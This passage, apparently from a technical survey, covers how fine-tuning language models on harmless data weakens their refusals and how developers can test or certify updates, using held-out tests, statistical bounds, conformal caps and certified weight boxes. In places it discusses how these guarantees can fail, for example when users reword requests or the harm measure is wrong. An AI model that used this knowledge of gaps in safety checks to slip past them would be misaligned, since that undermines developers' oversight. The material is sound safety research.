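θ̄ₜ = aθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)θₜ

The method needed no safety examples. With a = 0.25, the rate of unrefused requests was 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca. With a = 0.4, the rate on Dolly fell to 0%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, to 3.29.

The formula as written can't explain these results. After t steps, the original weights make up only 0.25ᵗ of the average, which is less than 0.1% after five steps. The average should therefore be almost identical to the latest model and about as harmful. Kim and colleagues' procedure probably pulls the weights back towards the original more strongly than the formula does.

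In one experiment, mixing the original and fine-tuned weights equally after training made the model much safer than the fully fine-tuned one, with little loss of usefulness. This fits the quadratic approximation, in which moving the weights half as far from the original does a quarter of the damage to safety.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

The choice of data can matter as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues also trained on ORCA, another collection of ordinary instructions, and their model refused all the harmful requests after 15,000 examples and all but 0.2% of them after 50,000.

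In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested which examples in Dolly, a harmless dataset, weaken a model's safety most. They measured the size of each example's gradient and trained models on different selections of 3,000 examples. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time before training. The rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples with medium gradients. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In a separate comparison, training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on their tasks.

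Bach and colleagues report that capping the length of each gradient wasn't enough to prevent the damage from examples with large gradients. They also used AdamW, which largely cancels differences in gradient size, so step size alone doesn't seem to explain the damage. The examples with large gradients were mostly classification and short-answer questions, where the target was a few words and the chat model would normally have written a paragraph. Training on them also moved the model's answers closer to those of the original base model, which had never learned to refuse.

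The method therefore skips these examples and trains only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. It computes these gradients at the current weights, so it doesn't depend on a ranking from the start of training. After Qwen3-4B learned four tasks in a row with this method, attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% with random selection and 16.6% with ordinary training.

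## Testing or certifying the finished update

Careful settings and well-chosen data make a loss of safety less likely but don't rule it out, and the developer still has to decide whether to release the finished model. One option is to test the model on data not used in training and discard it if it fails. Another is to work out in advance which weight values are safe and keep the model within them at every update. Both methods give a guarantee about the finished model, regardless of the number of training steps.

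### HC-RLHF: a final test on unused data

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a 2019 design for algorithms that may decline to return a solution. It has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
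2. Train a candidate model on the training set with a deliberately cautious limit on its average cost.
3. Let the candidate answer the prompts in the safety set, score the answers with the cost model, and compute a high-confidence upper bound on the true average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can keep the old model.

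If the m scores have mean C̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound is

C̄ + ts/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted chance of error. Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and m = 4,000. The bound then adds only about 0.02 standard deviations to the measured average.

The limit during training has the same form but a much larger margin, because training reuses the same prompts and the candidate can come to look safer on them than it is. The margin depends on the batch size. With 128 answers per batch (32 on each of the four GPUs), it would be about half a standard deviation, roughly 25 times the margin in the final test.

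### What the guarantee promises

Let alg(D) be whatever the algorithm returns from a random dataset D, and let g be the true average cost of the returned model minus τ. The theorem is

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

"No Solution Found" counts as safe, with g = 0, so at most 10% of runs return a model that exceeds the limit.

The 90% guarantee covers all runs, including those that return nothing, so a returned model may have less than a 90% chance of being safe. Suppose training always produces a candidate slightly over the safety limit, and the test wrongly passes 10% of them. Out of 100 runs, 90 return nothing and 10 return an unsafe model. The theorem still holds, but every returned model is unsafe. A pass is much stronger evidence of safety if the training method usually produces safe candidates.

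The t-test also assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 scores. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but needs scores with a known minimum and maximum. The published algorithm also mistakenly compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, so with τ = −12 it would approve a model whose average cost is around −1. Subtracting τ from every score first corrects this.

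The choice of cost model is a more serious weakness. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on rankings alone, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in Safe RLHF. The test can show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but not that this is a safe level.

### Results with three small models

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same kind of preference data as Safe RLHF. To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 examples resampled from the same data, and no run returned an unsafe model.

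If the 30 runs were independent, seeing no failures would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, seemingly because the cautious training limit alone kept them safe, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

In tests on Llama-3.2-3B with five limits from 0 down to −12 and one run each, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness 46 times and Safe RLHF 29 times, with 25 ties, a borderline significant difference. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF 55 to 30. A developer could probably get some of the same safety benefit by giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit, so the held-out test is the more important contribution.

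### How much 1,000 prompts can prove

For n independent scores between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

measured average + (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

If the cost on each prompt lies between 0 and 1, the added margin for 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence is √(ln 20/2000) ≈ 0.039. The developer can compare a new model with the reference by giving both the same prompts and recording the change in cost on each. Each change lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so the margin doubles. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints, a Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error δ by 20.

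| Measurement on 1,000 prompts | Margin, one model | Margin, 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Cost between 0 and 1 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| Paired change between −1 and 1 | 0.077 | 0.109 |

The upper bound on the change in the rate of harmful answers is the measured change plus 0.077. Proving that harm didn't rise at all requires this bound to be zero or less, so the new model would have to give at least 77 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 prompts than the reference model. That is impossible if the reference model gives only 40, because the bound would be +0.037 even if the new model gave none.

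With about 3,750 prompts, that perfect model would pass. A model that cut harmful answers from 40 to 30 per 1,000 would need about 60,000. If the true rate stayed the same, the model would pass only by luck, at most 5% of the time, however many prompts were used. A developer who expects no change therefore has to allow a small rise in harmful answers. Allowing ten more per 1,000 also takes about 60,000 prompts if the measured change is zero.

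Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose upper limit because it has to hold for every possible distribution of scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, a developer can use an exact binomial calculation instead. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses one for its confidence intervals. If a model gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the binomial upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is about 5.2%, compared with 7.9% from Hoeffding.

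An exact paired test helps even more. It ignores prompts on which the two models get the same verdict. Suppose the verdicts differ on 40 prompts, and the new model fixes 26 old failures and adds 14 new ones. If the true rate of harm hadn't fallen, a split at least this favourable would happen at most 4% of the time, so a drop from 40 to 28 failures is enough at 95% confidence. With 25 fixes and 15 new failures, that probability rises to 7.7%, and the developer can't rule out at the same confidence level that harm stayed the same or rose.

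All of these calculations need independent prompts. Ten rewordings of each of 100 requests make 1,000 prompts, but they may provide little more information than 100 independent ones.

Rarer harms need far larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model has to respond to 299 prompts without a harmful answer to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. For a rate of 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. A perfect result on 520 prompts hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77.

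Kaur argues that developers should look for more revealing tests instead of adding more prompts. One failed attempt at an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would give as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% case. These attack rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real ones before relying on such a test.

### Using the same test twice

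Choosing the best of several models by test score makes the winner look better than it is. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 classifiers that are all 86% accurate. On a test of 200 cases, the highest score among them will be 91.2% on average.

Testing many candidate updates can greatly increase the chance that a harmful one passes a safety test by luck. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates 100 candidate models, each slightly worse than a tolerance of 0.02 allows. Testing every candidate on 2,048 observations without correcting for the number of tests released a harmful model in 97.5% of runs. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' scores were independent, whereas checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the uncorrected error rate would probably be lower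 in practice.

The developer can also use separate data to pick one checkpoint, then test only that one. This takes extra prompts, but the margin on 1,000 test prompts goes back to 0.039.

A simple correction for testing 20 checkpoints is valid if the developer chose them before testing. If the developer retrains in response to the scores, information about the test prompts leaks into the next model. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) limits this leak by revealing only whether a model passed, and divides the allowed error among all possible sequences of results.

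If the developer stops at the first pass, another test happens only after an unbroken run of failures, so dividing the allowed error probability by 20 is still enough for 20 tests. If testing continues after a pass, each result can change how the model is trained next, and 20 rounds could involve more than a million different models. Dividing the error probability equally among all of them raises the margin from 0.055 to 0.092. The increase is modest because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Revealing exact scores would create far more possible sequences of results.

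### Scaling the model back

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects the whole model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far the new model's answers may depart from those of a safe reference model. They cap the ratio

π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≤ β

where π is the new model and π₀ the reference. A very small β gives back nearly the reference model, and a large one leaves the new model almost unchanged. To choose β, they reweight scored answers from the reference model to estimate how much harm each cap would allow. They start with the safest cap and loosen it only while every cap so far has met the limit, with an allowance for sampling error. The system then generates answers and rejects some of them, so that those it keeps follow the capped probabilities.

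Searching in this order addresses the selection problem, because picking the least conservative model that looks safe would favour models whose harm is underestimated. The guarantee limits expected harm, averaged over possible calibration datasets and new prompts. A method that allowed 2% harm after half of all calibrations and 8% after the rest would therefore meet a limit of 5%. HC-RLHF's guarantee is stricter in this respect because it limits how often the returned model exceeds the budget.

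Prinster and colleagues' experiments include tests on false claims in medical answers and on molecule design, but none on harmful requests. Long answers could be difficult for the method. If the new model makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely, so it may be hard to find a cap on this increase that allows useful changes but not harmful ones.

### Certifying a region of weights

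A limit on weight movement can replace the final test only if the developer knows how quickly the rate of unsafe answers can change as the weights move. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that if this rate changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the weights a distance r changes it by at most Lr. But the paper doesn't estimate L, and it states that this bound is not a safety certificate.

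Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate the permitted region directly. They look for a connected set T of weights that contains the current model and satisfies

c(θ′) ≤ b for every θ′ in T

A locally invariant domain, T, is a set of model weights with a safety certificate that covers every point in it. Once the developer has T, they can use any training method to produce an update. If the updated weights lie outside T, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside. They don't need a new safety test, because the certificate already covers that point.

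Ideally, T would be the maximal region, the largest set with this property. Finding that set is intractable for a neural network, so the method restricts T to a box in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Projection then only requires setting any weight outside its range to the nearest limit.

The two-weight example from earlier shows how much usefulness can be lost by considering only a box of safe weights. With a budget of 0.05, the safe weights form a disc of radius about 0.548. The largest box inside it that contains the starting point runs from −1 to 0 in x and from −0.224 to 0.224 in y. The best point in the box lowers the utility loss by 0.224, compared with 0.275 for the best point in the disc. Most of the box doesn't help with this task, because the model is less useful where x is negative.

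With a budget of 0, the starting model is on the edge of the disc, and the largest box shrinks to a line along which utility never improves. The starting model therefore needs to meet the limit with some slack, or there may be no useful region to certify.

### How the box gets its certificate

To check a box of weights, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of outputs that a network can produce when its weights vary within their limits. For example, a classifier might flag a text as hateful when a weighted sum of its features is positive. If the features are (2, −1) and the weights are (1, 0.5), the sum is 1.5. If each weight may move by 0.3, the lowest possible sum is 0.7 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so every classifier in that box still flags the text.

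In a deeper network, the range of each layer's output becomes the range of the next layer's input. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. To find a large box, the method rewards size and uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize boxes whose worst-case performance breaks the limit. It then checks the final box against the exact requirement.

The certificate comes from a finite sample, so it needs a margin as well. For a cost between 0 and 1 and N examples, the worst-case average over the box must satisfy

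sample average ≤ b − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is again 0.039. This bound therefore can't certify a starting model with a measured harm rate of 4% for any budget below 7.9%, even if the box contains only that model.

One such margin can cover every model in the box, because the calculation uses the worst case for each example. But this works only if the examples weren't used to choose the box, so a strict guarantee needs fresh examples for the final check. The method also saves several boxes during the search, so certifying all of them on the same examples requires a correction like the one for 20 checkpoints.

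### What the fine-tuning experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built on large pretrained models, including embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. They froze these models and certified only one linear layer on top, which has thousands of weights instead of billions. In one test, they trained the layer to detect hate speech on one dataset, computed a safe box, and then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. In another, they extended an English sentiment classifier to other languages.

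The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, and actual accuracy after the update was usually higher than the guaranteed minimum. The constraint sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new task. The guarantees cover classification accuracy, and none of the tests certified a language model's refusals or other text.

Extending the method to a whole language model would be hard. The calculated ranges grow looser with depth and width, so the permitted movement in early layers can shrink to almost nothing. The basic calculation also assumes that activation functions always increase, which those in Llama and Qwen models don't.

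Knowing something about the next task helps a lot. In a test on handwritten digits, a small image network reached only 20% accuracy on its second task when its weights had to stay within an ordinary box. The researchers then used a few examples of the new task to find the weights that mattered most for it. They froze the other 82.5% and gave the important ones more room to move, which raised accuracy to 73%. Results varied widely between runs, but the gain shows why the largest box isn't necessarily the most useful.

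### SafeAdapt: checking every dangerous state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified boxes to reinforcement learning. In its main test, an agent crosses a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then learns a new map with holes in different places. The goal is for the agent to remain safe on the old map.

The developer supplies a rule that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. SafeAdapt lists every state with an unsafe action and looks for a box of weights within which the policy's most likely action in those states is always safe. Because the most likely action can change abruptly, the method uses a smoother condition, which requires the combined probability of a state's M safe actions to exceed M/(M + 1).

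With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions must together have more than 75% of the probability. At least one of them then has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less, so the most likely action is safe. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every dangerous state has a safe action, that the starting policy passes, and that the policy always takes its most likely action. If it instead sampled actions according to its probabilities, it could still take the unsafe action almost a quarter of the time.

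The table shows how often the agent stayed safe on the old map after learning the new one, followed by its success rate on the new map. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that penalizes changes to important weights.

| Method | 4 × 4 map | 8 × 8 map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| EWC | 60%, 100% | 12%, 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100%, 100% | 100%, 88% |

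SafeAdapt kept the agent perfectly safe on the old map with little loss of performance. In a second game, with poisoned apples, the agent stayed safe in every dangerous state and earned as much reward on the new task as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Both games are tiny problems, though, and the networks had hidden layers of only 64 or 256 units.

The method has no sampling error because it checks every dangerous state. A language model's state is the whole text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word texts. That is too many to check, so a developer would have to test a sample of prompts instead, and a guarantee based on a sample can fail.

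### Sampling-based weight projection

Calculating a certified box requires access to the inside of the network. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, use only measurements of the safety cost at different weights. Their method, SCPO, keeps a record of recent weight changes and the cost that followed each one. From these it estimates a safe region around the current model, using the smoothness bound

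c(θ) + g_c · Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ b

where Δ is the proposed change. It then moves the task step to the nearest combination of recorded changes that meets a cautious version of this bound.

Including the curvature term fixes the problem plain projection had in the two-weight example. With exact gradients, a task step of (0.1, 0.1) becomes about (−0.007, 0.082), which leaves the cost at exactly 0 instead of 0.01. The sampled version is more conservative and can only combine directions already recorded, so it may find no useful step.

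L is unknown, so SCPO estimates it from the recorded changes. Before accepting a step, it measures the cost at the new weights. If the cost is over the limit, it raises its estimate of L and tries again. If the first model passes this check, so does every model accepted after it. Cao and colleagues call this safety by induction.

The experiments used two small problems. In the first, a network had to fit a curve without its output ever going beyond ±1.4, although the curve itself did. A network trained with SCPO followed the curve where it could and flattened out at the limit, whereas one trained with a fixed penalty still exceeded the limit. In the second, a controller learned from a deliberately harmful teacher. It moved towards the teacher's behaviour but could still bring the system to rest from the states that the original safe controller could handle.

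The guarantee covers only the cases checked, such as 64 points on the curve in the first problem. For a language model, SCPO would have to run a safety test at every step. Reusing the same 1,000 prompts for 1,000 steps would bring back the problem of repeated testing, and using 1,000 new prompts at each step would require a million prompts.

### New kinds of prompts and wrong measures of harm

A sampling guarantee applies to prompts that resemble the test prompts. Suppose a test shows that a model gives harmful answers to at most 5% of prompts. If 10% of its users later send a new kind of request that gets a harmful answer 60% of the time, the overall rate could reach 10.5%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and that users may reword requests to avoid detection.

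A developer can test known categories separately, but each result is then less precise. With ten categories of 100 prompts each, the margin for a single category is 0.163 after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 0.039 for the overall average. The categories also can't include uses that nobody has thought of. *Mind the GAP* found that models that are safe in text aren't necessarily safe when they operate software tools, so a certificate for written answers may be weak evidence that an agent is safe.

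Certified regions are also limited by the examples used to certify them. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) found a related problem with uncertified regions. It compared four ways of finding the weights responsible for safety and found that the weights differed between datasets and that their overlaps did not converge. Protecting the weights found with one set of prompts may therefore leave safety on other prompts unprotected.

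More data doesn't correct a wrong measure of harm either, because any bias in a learned harm score carries over in full to the upper bound. An exact proof also depends on its definition of harm. If an engineer leaves one hole off the list of dangers on the frozen lake, SafeAdapt can certify a policy that leads the agent into that hole.
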